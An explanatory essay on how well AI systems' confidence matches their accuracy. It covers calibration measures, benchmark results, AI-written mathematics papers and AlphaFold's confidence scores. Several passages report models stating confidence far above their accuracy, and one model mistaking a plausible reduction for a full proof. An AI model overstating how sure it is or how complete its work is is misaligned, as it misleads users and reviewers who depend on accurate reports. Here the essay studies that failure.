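# Why the confident judgements of learned AI systems are accurate on hard questions, when they are

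## What needs explaining when an AI system is confidently right?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting many adjustable numbers to data or rewards, rather than from rules written by hand. The language models behind chatbots are learned systems, and so are the programs that predict protein structures. People now ask these systems questions in hard domains, fields where nobody can directly check the answer when it arrives. The questions might concern the shape of a protein that no laboratory has measured, the outcome of an election, a proof that runs to hundreds of pages, or a moral dilemma. The systems often answer with high confidence, which raises the questions of how often their confident answers are right and why they are right when they are.

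The zeros of the Riemann zeta function carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is the conjecture that every zero, apart from some easily described ones, has real part 1/2. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased language model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had proved such a bound for any fixed number below 1. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when the article came out, so why should anyone expect it to be right?

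Reading the proof would be the best way to find out whether it is right, but few people can, and it may take them months. An outsider has to judge it by the rest of the batch. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the batch to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain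 errors, possibly serious ones.

The quality of the batch suggests that the zeta result is probably right, or nearly right. But OpenAI did not choose the batch at random. It posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times. Sutherland wants the failures published too, which seems fair, because without them nobody outside the company can work out the model's success rate or how much of the batch's quality is due to human selection. The zeta result may also be atypical of the batch because its claim is so spectacular.

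The model's training is the other place to look for a reason. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous amount of text, piece by piece, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the model further using examples of good answers, human preferences (people compare two answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable), and verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check, such as a known answer, a test that runs the model's code, or a proof checker, determines which attempts become more probable. Nobody had an answer key for the zeta function, so any help that training gave there presumably came from training on other questions.

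### Four facts that pass for one

To call a system "confidently right" is to run together at least four facts:

- The system is right on average, over some stated range of questions. Its tendency to give true answers over that range is its reliability.
- It is right more often when it is confident than when it is not. This is discrimination.
- Its confidence equals its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right. This is calibration.
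- It is accurate on cases beyond the ones that anybody checked.

A model's accuracy, its calibration and its success on new questions can need separate explanations. If a model's pretraining text contains the answers to most of the questions on an exam, that may explain why it does well on the exam. It doesn't explain why the model's confidence drops on the questions it gets wrong (if it does), let alone why the model would do well on a question whose answer appears in no text. A developer can also fix an overconfident model's calibration without improving any of its answers, by lowering every confidence until the average matches the model's accuracy.

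Confidence itself needs some care, because a language model offers several signals that go by that name. A model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y the answer and y_t its t-th piece. This is the probability that the model will produce certain words, not the probability that the words are true. If a true answer has a hundred natural phrasings, the model may give each of them a low probability. The alternatives are to ask the model for a number ("how sure are you, in percent?"), or to sample the answer many times and count how often the samples agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that such signals are not interchangeable, since one model can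 have well-calibrated output probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. A chatbot user normally sees only the words, and a mathematical manuscript usually presents its theorem as proved, without a confidence number.

### Three systems, each right 75 times in 100

Two measures do most of the work in this field. Suppose a system gives N answers. Let p_i be its confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

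$$BS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. The expected calibration error instead sorts the answers into M bins by confidence and compares, within each bin B_m, the share of right answers with the average confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

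Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right. System A assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 30 are right. System B assigns 75% to every answer, and System C assigns 95% to every answer.

At 90% confidence, System A's 45 right answers add 0.01 each and its five wrong ones add 0.81 each, for a subtotal of 4.5. At 60% confidence, its 30 right answers add 0.16 each and its 20 wrong ones add 0.36 each, for a subtotal of 12. Dividing the total of 16.5 by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.165. The other two scores are calculated the same way. The last column below shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Researchers call this AUROC and use it to measure discrimination.

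| System | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.165 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2275 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's confidence scores help a user decide which answers to trust. A user who acts only on A's 90% answers will be wrong five times in 50. B gives every answer the same confidence, so its user can either act on all of them and be wrong 25 times in 100, or act on none. B's user still knows how many errors to expect, whereas C's user expects five in 100 and gets 25.

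The Brier score can be split into three parts. The first depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 here, which is B's score. The second, discrimination, lowers the score. The accuracy of each of A's two groups is 0.15 from the overall accuracy, so A scores 0.15² = 0.0225 lower than B. The third is miscalibration, which adds 0.20² = 0.04 to C's score because C's confidence is always off by 0.20. A system can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Adding nine points to all of A's confidences, making them 99% and 69%, leaves the AUROC at 0.70 but raises the calibration error to 0.09. The Brier score is then about 0.173, still better than that of the perfectly calibrated System B.

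Real data show the same split between calibration and discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals: stated confidence, consensus in the model's behaviour, and a reading of its internal states. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to distinguish in this experiment. Yet the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution (the discrimination part of the Brier score) of stated confidence. The pooled figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so the size of that gap deserves some caution. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which examines when a company could use a model's answer without human review, also found the opposite combination, in which some methods had large calibration errors but higher resolution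 than all but one of their rivals.

Calibration error is the weaker of the two measures. A system can reach zero error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, as B does, and a real system's result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. A real test of 100 answers would also be less tidy than this example. Among 50 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right, luck alone typically moves the number of right answers by about two. Both measures need only a confidence and a verdict on correctness for each answer, which most benchmarks already supply. Developers rarely use these measures, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports on nine recent models and found that none reported calibration.

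All three scores come from answers that somebody has already marked, so they don't measure accuracy beyond those cases. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, defines accuracy relative to a distribution, meaning a source that produces cases with certain frequencies. If the test cases come at random from that source, and nobody used them to build or choose the system, then the success rate on the test is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future cases from the same source. This guarantee lapses when cases differ from those in training or testing, which is known as distribution shift. With language models, it is hard even to say which cases are new, because their training took in most of the internet. An open problem about the zeta function is surely new in one sense, but it is much harder to say whether it resembles the problems on which somebody could check the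 model.

### Where the verdict is missing

Every formula above contains y_i, which records whether the answer was right. A domain is hard because y_i is missing when the system answers, and it can be missing in four ways.

Some answers, such as those in research mathematics, can be checked but only with a lot of work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in early 2026, concedes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A Lean version makes part of the checking easy, though less of it than one might think. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous object, which is part of one of the million-dollar Millennium problems. Five physicists took about two weeks to accept it, relying on roughly a million lines of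 Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

The physicists Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* still calls it simply untrue that the material solves half of the Millennium problem. More computer checking of the same theorem would not end that dispute, because the dispute is about what the theorem amounts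 to. An earlier OpenAI proof, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, had a related problem. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that its Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution.

Other answers can be checked later, such as an election forecast on election night, or a predicted protein structure if a laboratory measures the protein. These are the best cases for research on this subject, because a system can give its answer before anyone knows the correct one.

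A third sort of answer can be checked only in part. A clerk can look up whether the cases cited in a legal memorandum exist (language models have sometimes invented them), but there is no such test for whether the memorandum builds the best available argument from them. Much of what people ask of language models is like this. Many answers are acceptable, and how to define a correct one is still an open research problem. People could therefore mistake a good score on the checkable part for a good score on the whole.

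Finally, some questions have no agreed way to check the answer, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. Thoughtful people disagree about the answers, about what would count as evidence, and in some cases about whether a correct answer exists. We can still measure how often a system agrees with a panel of philosophers, but we would need a further argument to call that accuracy.

### Why a system is accurate, and how it reached one answer

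An AI system's accuracy needs explaining only where its answers are right. If the zeta proof contains a sign error of its own, then an account of how the model mastered the zeros of the zeta function explains something that never happened. A plausible account of the model's training may raise our expectations, but it doesn't establish that the answers are right. On 5 October, such an account would have seemed just as plausible for the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on the 7th.

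Explaining why a system is accurate is also different from explaining how it computed one output. Grote and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Tracing one photograph through the classifier could show that a patch of snow produced the label "wolf", which would explain that output. But if the classifier does well on its test photographs, it does so because most of the wolves in them stand in snow and most of the huskies don't, which a trace of a single image can't show. The same computation would mislabel a husky standing in snow. Similarly, the ten summaries of the model's reasoning in OpenAI's release may show how it found ten results, but they don't show what share of the 722 manuscripts is sound.

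Philosophers disagree about how much people need to know about a system's inner workings. Defenders of computational reliabilism, a view about when to trust the output of opaque programs, hold that a good record and the right external safeguards can be enough. The philosopher Eamon Duede objects that people can examine the procedure by which a scientific instrument produces a reading, but the opacity of learned systems rules this out. (Philosophers of mathematics have a related dispute, known as the reliability challenge, over what it takes to explain why beliefs match the facts.) Both sides seem partly right about the classifier. A good record on photographs like the ones to come would be reason enough to rely on it, but someone who knew about the snow would also know which photographs not to use it on.

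## How often are confident answers to hard questions right?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of questions with known answers. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time, but results varied widely by model and test. On questions from a law-school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On a reading test, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%.

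A similar-sounding statistic answers a different question. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, found that 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence above 80, and only 15 with one below 50. This is the share of wrong answers that were confident, whereas a user needs the share of confident answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and is over 80% sure of 850 of the right answers and 72 of the wrong ones. Then 72% of its errors are confident, yet 92% of its confident answers are right. A model that gets only 500 right, and is over 80% sure of 450 right answers and 360 wrong ones, has the same 72%, but its confident answers are right just 56% of the time. (The audit also reports that models claiming 90% to 100% confidence were right far less often than that.)

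### Three ways to get a confidence out of a model

Stated numbers, output probabilities and agreement among samples can each mislead a tester, in different ways.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, but it may carry no information about whether the answer is right. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models on 153 student assignments, with each model giving a mark and a confidence from 0 to 100. Claude's confidence averaged 60, GPT's 77 and Gemini's 88, and each model gave its most common number in 39% to 56% of calls. Higher confidence did not go with smaller errors for any of the models, and for GPT and Gemini it went with slightly larger ones. Even where stated numbers do carry information, they tend to be coarse. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers that ordinary chat models gave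 on one test were multiples of five.

On a multiple-choice question, a tester can measure a model's confidence without asking for it, by reading off the probabilities the model gives "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next token (a token is a piece of text). These token probabilities are less informative when the model reasons before it answers. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is any good. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence as a main analysis, but moved the comparison to an appendix for this reason. For the three models they could compare, the token probabilities were usually higher than the stated numbers and slightly worse calibrated. For many commercial models, testers can see only the top few token probabilities, or none.

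Agreement among samples can measure a model's confidence even when the model never mentions it. But a model that makes the same mistake in nine samples out of ten is scored as 90% confident in that answer. The tester also has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for a number and hard for a proof. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the method takes more computing time than answering the question, so it can't help decide whether a question is worth that time.

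### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They tested six chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, and five reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. All were from 2025 or earlier. The tests ranged from science trivia to logic puzzles. In one, HaluEval, the models only had to estimate how likely supplied answers were to be right. About half of these answers were deliberately false, and 52% were right. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, and o3's was 54%.

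The models were mostly underconfident on the science and reading tests, where they rarely made mistakes, and many were badly overconfident on the logic puzzles from the law-school test. The puzzles were not equally hard for every model, though:

| Model | Right | Average confidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | +50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | +26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | +4 |
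| o3 | 97% | 82% | −15 |

All four models were given the same 86 puzzles, so the difference can't come from the questions. GPT-4o did only somewhat better than chance (20%), but its confidence was higher than o3's.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and they have documented it in people since the 1970s. It is awkward to test because the usual measure of a test's difficulty, the share of wrong answers, is also one of the two quantities used to calculate overconfidence. If bad luck lowers a model's accuracy by three points, the test looks three points harder and the model looks three points more overconfident. Such luck can't produce a gap of 50 points, but a measure of difficulty that avoids this shared error would still be useful.

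LifeEval, the test that Michael and colleagues built for the purpose, supplies one. The model learns that an American man, say, has lived to at least 25. It guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No individual man is involved. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the chance q_i that a person of a given sex who reaches age i dies at that age, and from these the true probability for any guess follows. For a guess k, a radius r, a minimum age a and a sex s, it is

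$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

S_i is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, so each term of the sum is the chance of dying at age i. The difficulty of the question is one minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. This difficulty depends on the life tables, not on the model.

At a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, and their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. At 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. So the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even when the tester set the difficulty independently. If a model always makes the best guess but never changes its confidence, each extra point of difficulty lowers its accuracy by a point and raises its overconfidence by a point, so the slope of overconfidence against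 difficulty is 1. A model whose confidence follows the true probability has a slope of 0. The effect was much stronger in the chat models, whose slopes averaged 0.73, than in the reasoning models, whose slopes averaged 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with difficulty.

Life tables are public, and some of the models had probably seen them in training. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. The hard-easy effect remains after excluding every answer that shows any sign of the tables, but that leaves about 40 questions for each of these three models, and o3's slope rises from 0.19 to 0.41 on those questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence for reasoning models, because it almost never showed any sign of the tables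 and still had a slope of 0.18.

### How much of the effect is statistics?

A perfectly calibrated system can show a hard-easy effect. Suppose a system answers 400 questions. On 200 easy ones it has a 90% chance of being right, and on 200 hard ones a 50% chance. It can't tell for certain which are which: a quarter of the easy questions look hard to it and a quarter of the hard ones look easy. The questions that look easy are then 150 easy ones, of which it gets 135 right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 25 right. That is 160 out of 200, so it states 80%. By the same arithmetic it gets 120 of the 200 hard-looking questions right, and states 60%. Both numbers are exactly correct. Now the tester, who knows the real difficulty, sorts the answers:

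| Questions | Right | Average confidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 easy | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| 200 hard | 50% | 65% | +15 |

The gap comes from noise in the system's estimates of difficulty, not from a mistake by the system. The noise makes its confidence vary less than its accuracy, which becomes visible when questions are sorted by difficulty. Michael and colleagues regard this as the simplest explanation of the effect in people, citing work from the 1990s by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu. The gap still matters to someone who uses this system only for hard questions, because its answers will be right 50% of the time while its confidence averages 65%.

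I don't think noise of this kind excuses the chat models on LifeEval, because there the question announces its own difficulty. -->

The reasoning models mostly lowered their confidence when the radius was one year rather than 20, as a system would if it used the information it was given, since a smaller radius is harder to hit.

The way testers choose questions can have the same result. Suppose a new model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and states 80% confidence every time, which is perfect calibration. An older model failed 200 of the same questions, and the new one, which shares some of its weaknesses, gets 100 of those right. A tester who keeps only those 200 questions will find the new model right 50% of the time at 80% confidence, a 30-point gap that comes entirely from the selection. LifeEval avoids this problem because nobody chose its questions based on which ones models failed.

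### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known hard benchmark, has 2,500 expert-written questions with short answers that a program can mark. A submitted question went forward only if several leading models got it wrong or, where it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screening.

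When the benchmark came out, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. These figures alone don't show how much of the error came from the models' overconfidence and how much from the filter, which removed questions that models answered correctly. If a single model had done all the filtering, it would have answered about 57,000 of the 70,000 submissions correctly, or 81%. Had it stated 81% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated over all the submissions but 81 points overconfident on the ones that survived. In reality several models did the filtering, so each of them probably failed more than the 13,000 submissions that survived and was less than 81% accurate.

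The leaderboard uses a root-mean-square version of calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 research-level proof tasks, also adopts:

$$RMSCE = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N} \bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

Calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight, so it is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. In August 2025 the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right 25% of the time, with a calibration error of 50. By late November 2026 the leader was right 55% of the time, with an error of 39.

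Much of the fall in calibration error since launch could have happened without any change in the models' confidence. A model that always states 93% confidence has an error of 85 when it is right 8% of the time, and an error of 38 when it is right 55% of the time. The second and third models on the November list have nearly identical accuracies, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The second model's average confidence can't have been above about 67%, so models can be less confident on these questions, but greater accuracy doesn't automatically make them so. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is next, at 46.1%, with no calibration error listed. Developers' own reports seldom supply such missing figures, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name the GPT-4 technical report as an earlier exception.

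Mistakes in the answer key also account for some of the recorded errors. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong, and as models improve, such cases will make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

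### ConfidenceBench

The same encyclopedia article gives February 2026 calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ConfidenceBench, a very different test, and found errors of about 7 and 9 for the same two models. The formulas differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap. Calibration error evidently depends on the questions a model is asked, so any figure needs to be reported with the questions that produced it.

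ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four groups: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recalling particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The first author wrote them all without help from a language model. Each model answered the set three times, giving a probability with each answer. One human volunteer answered it once, with internet access and a minute per question.

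The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. This is an odd standard for a model that gets most questions right, since it could improve its score just by stating more sensible confidences. The last column below gives a more suitable comparison, a(1 − a), which is the score of a model that has the same accuracy a and states a as its confidence every time.

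| | Right | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three scores are practically equal, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's comes more from being right, and the volunteer's comes more from recognizing which answers were likely to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence was slightly less informative than giving the same confidence for every answer, and Flash-Lite's was much less so, although it is among the newer models. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The small differences should not be given much weight, because a model's accuracy on 200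 questions varies by about three points depending on which questions are chosen, and one volunteer can't represent people in general.

The unknowable questions complicate the hard-easy effect. The volunteer got 28% of them right, about what guessing would give. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, presumably because the answer options contained clues, so they were underconfident on what should have been the hardest group. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions, which look answerable. Difficulty seems to hurt calibration most when the question gives no sign of being hard.

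### The chance that this answer is right, and the chance that the model gets it right

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish response calibration, in which confidence matches the chance that a particular answer is right, from capability calibration, in which confidence matches the chance that the model will get the question right.

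Let μ be the share of correct answers if the model answered one question endlessly many times, s the confidence, and C the verdict on a single answer (1 or 0). Then the average squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - C)^2\bigr] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The first term is the capability error, and the second is the randomness of the model's own answers. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and states 60%, its capability error is zero. Its score still averages 0.24 when the stated confidence is compared with one answer at a time, because each answer is either right or wrong. Averaging over questions gives the paper's theorem that the capability score is the expected response score minus the average randomness.

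Whether the correctness of a single answer or the model's success rate matters more depends on the use. A patient who has one answer wants to know whether that answer is right. A mathematician with a proof checker can let the model try many times and keep any proof that passes, so the mathematician cares about the chance of at least one success in k tries. This is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, where μ is the chance that a single try succeeds. If μ is 0.3, at least one of four tries succeeds 76% of the time. The mathematician can't work out this chance just from knowing for certain that the first try failed.

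To measure μ, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three small open models on seven benchmarks. They also asked each model to state, without seeing an answer, how likely it was to get the question right. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a capability error of 0.046 on grade-school arithmetic problems and 0.409 on competition problems, where picking its confidence at random would have given an error of 0.280. The error for gpt-oss-20b also rose on the competition problems, but only from 0.025 to 0.058, so its stated confidence remained useful.

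A correction fitted on questions whose answers had been marked right or wrong removed much of the error in stated confidence. It adjusts the confidence numbers without reversing their order, and on a set of difficult factual questions it cut Qwen3-8B's error from 0.467 to 0.027. Part of that improvement was probably easy to achieve, because when a model gets nearly every question wrong, lowering almost all its confidence numbers is enough. The correction also needs marked questions of the same kind, which hard domains don't have.

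### Do language models still "mostly know what they know"?

Modern work on this subject goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). One of its methods is to show a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and take the probability the model assigns to "True" as its confidence. The paper became the standard reference for the claim that a language model can give calibrated confidence when asked in the right way.

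Later results support a weaker version of that claim. On some tasks, models' confidence ranks their answers fairly well, but the stated levels are unreliable. In the study by Michael and colleagues, stated confidence on LifeEval had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But the levels were often wrong, and on the essay-marking task stated confidence gave no useful information. Yang and colleagues adapted the 2022 method by leaving out the proposed answer and asking whether the model could answer the question. With Qwen3-8B, the error on difficult factual questions was 0.601, about twice that of random confidence. This isn't a fair replication, because the model had no answer to inspect, but it shows that the method's success doesn't automatically carry over to a similar question or a later model.

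### Questions without an answer key

Every benchmark question has an answer that somebody already knows, and most have answers short enough for a program to mark. Open questions differ in both respects. They are also a selected group, because people have either tried and failed to answer them or never tried.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent up to three weeks on them. After the researchers removed conjectures that somebody had already settled or that had faulty statements, 87 remained. The model's average confidence was 62%, but it settled only nine of them, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would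 have scored by saying 50% every time.

The system's ranking of the conjectures was more accurate than the probabilities it gave them. When a conjecture that it settled was compared with one that it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. The system settled four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or above, and five of the other 70. But it settled only nine in total, and five of those came from two groups of linked problems, so the ranking could easily look better or worse on another list.

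The model's choice of its own problems doesn't explain the gap. In the worked example with 400 questions, the answers given at 80% were right 80% of the time, so a tester could have picked out the confident ones without making the system look overconfident. Picking questions by difficulty, however, can make even a calibrated system look overconfident. A more likely cause of the gap is that people had already filtered the problems by solving the easier ones. A plausible approach to an open problem is weaker evidence of a solution than the same approach to a textbook exercise, because other people have probably tried it. The researchers report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof.

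Even this experiment measured only whether the model could predict its own success. For 75 of the 87 conjectures, the model made partial progress and claimed no solution, so it presented no false theorem in those cases. The experiment did not measure how often a finished proof is wrong when the model presents it as right and no checker has reviewed it, which a mathematician who receives such a proof would need to know.

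## What happened when confident predictions were checked later?

The geometric-analysis experiment produced few finished proofs that anyone could check. In other fields, learned systems have made thousands of predictions before they had access to the correct answers. The longest record of such predictions is in protein structure.

### AlphaFold and the blind test

A protein is a chain of units called residues. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take years. A contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has been held every two years since 1994. Teams predict the structures of proteins from their sequences of residues before laboratories have released, or in some cases finished, their measurements. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

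AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won the 2020 round of CASP by a wide margin, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main accuracy scale. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had spent a decade trying to work out one protein's structure from X-ray data, and his group solved it in half an hour using AlphaFold's prediction.

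AlphaFold also gives every residue a confidence between 0 and 100, called pLDDT. This is a prediction of how well the residue will score on a measure called lDDT, which compares distances between residues in the predicted and the measured structure:

$$\mathrm{lDDT}_i = \frac{100}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{1}{4} \sum_{t \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij}| < t\,\bigr]$$

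N_i is the set of residues within 15 ångströms of residue i in the measured structure, d_ij is the measured distance between residues i and j, and d̂_ij is the predicted distance. Suppose a residue has 20 such neighbours, and the predicted distance is within 0.5 ångströms of the measured one for 10 of them, within 1 for 14, within 2 for 18 and within 4 for all 20. The four shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the residue's score is their average, 77.5.

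During training, AlphaFold predicts structures that laboratories have already measured, so the true lDDT of each residue is available. A small part of the network learns to guess it. It spreads its probability over 50 bins, each two points wide, and training rewards it for putting probability on the bin that contains the true score. The pLDDT is the average of the bin midpoints v_b, weighted by these probabilities p_b:

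$$\mathrm{pLDDT}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{50} p_b \, v_b$$

A pLDDT of 90 means an expected accuracy score (lDDT) of 90, not a 90% chance of being right. On 10,795 protein chains that laboratories had released after AlphaFold's training data ended, Jumper and colleagues found that true lDDT rose almost exactly point for point with pLDDT. The confidence was therefore about right on average, but the correlation was 0.76, so it could be well off for a single chain.

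The comparisons so far all use structures that crystallographers built from their data, partly by interpretation. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) went back a step in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. They took 102 maps of electron density, the more direct product of an X-ray experiment, which they had made without reference to the structures in the public database. The automated procedure behind the maps started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias left in them would probably favour AlphaFold. Even so, the database structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and AlphaFold's predictions had one of 0.56. Their results by confidence level show both how useful pLDDT is and where it fails:

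| pLDDT of the residue | Median error (ångströms) | Off by more than 2 ångströms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Residues with higher confidence scores tend to be predicted more accurately, but one in ten of the most confident positions is off by more than the width of an atom, which is enough to mislead someone designing a drug to fit the protein. Some of these errors occur when two parts of a protein each have the right shape but the angle between them is wrong. pLDDT is barely affected by this because it is based on neighbours within 15 ångströms, though AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of error in the relative position of distant parts. Other errors arise because a protein's shape can depend on what it is bound to, and AlphaFold 2 receives only the sequence and related sequences or structures.

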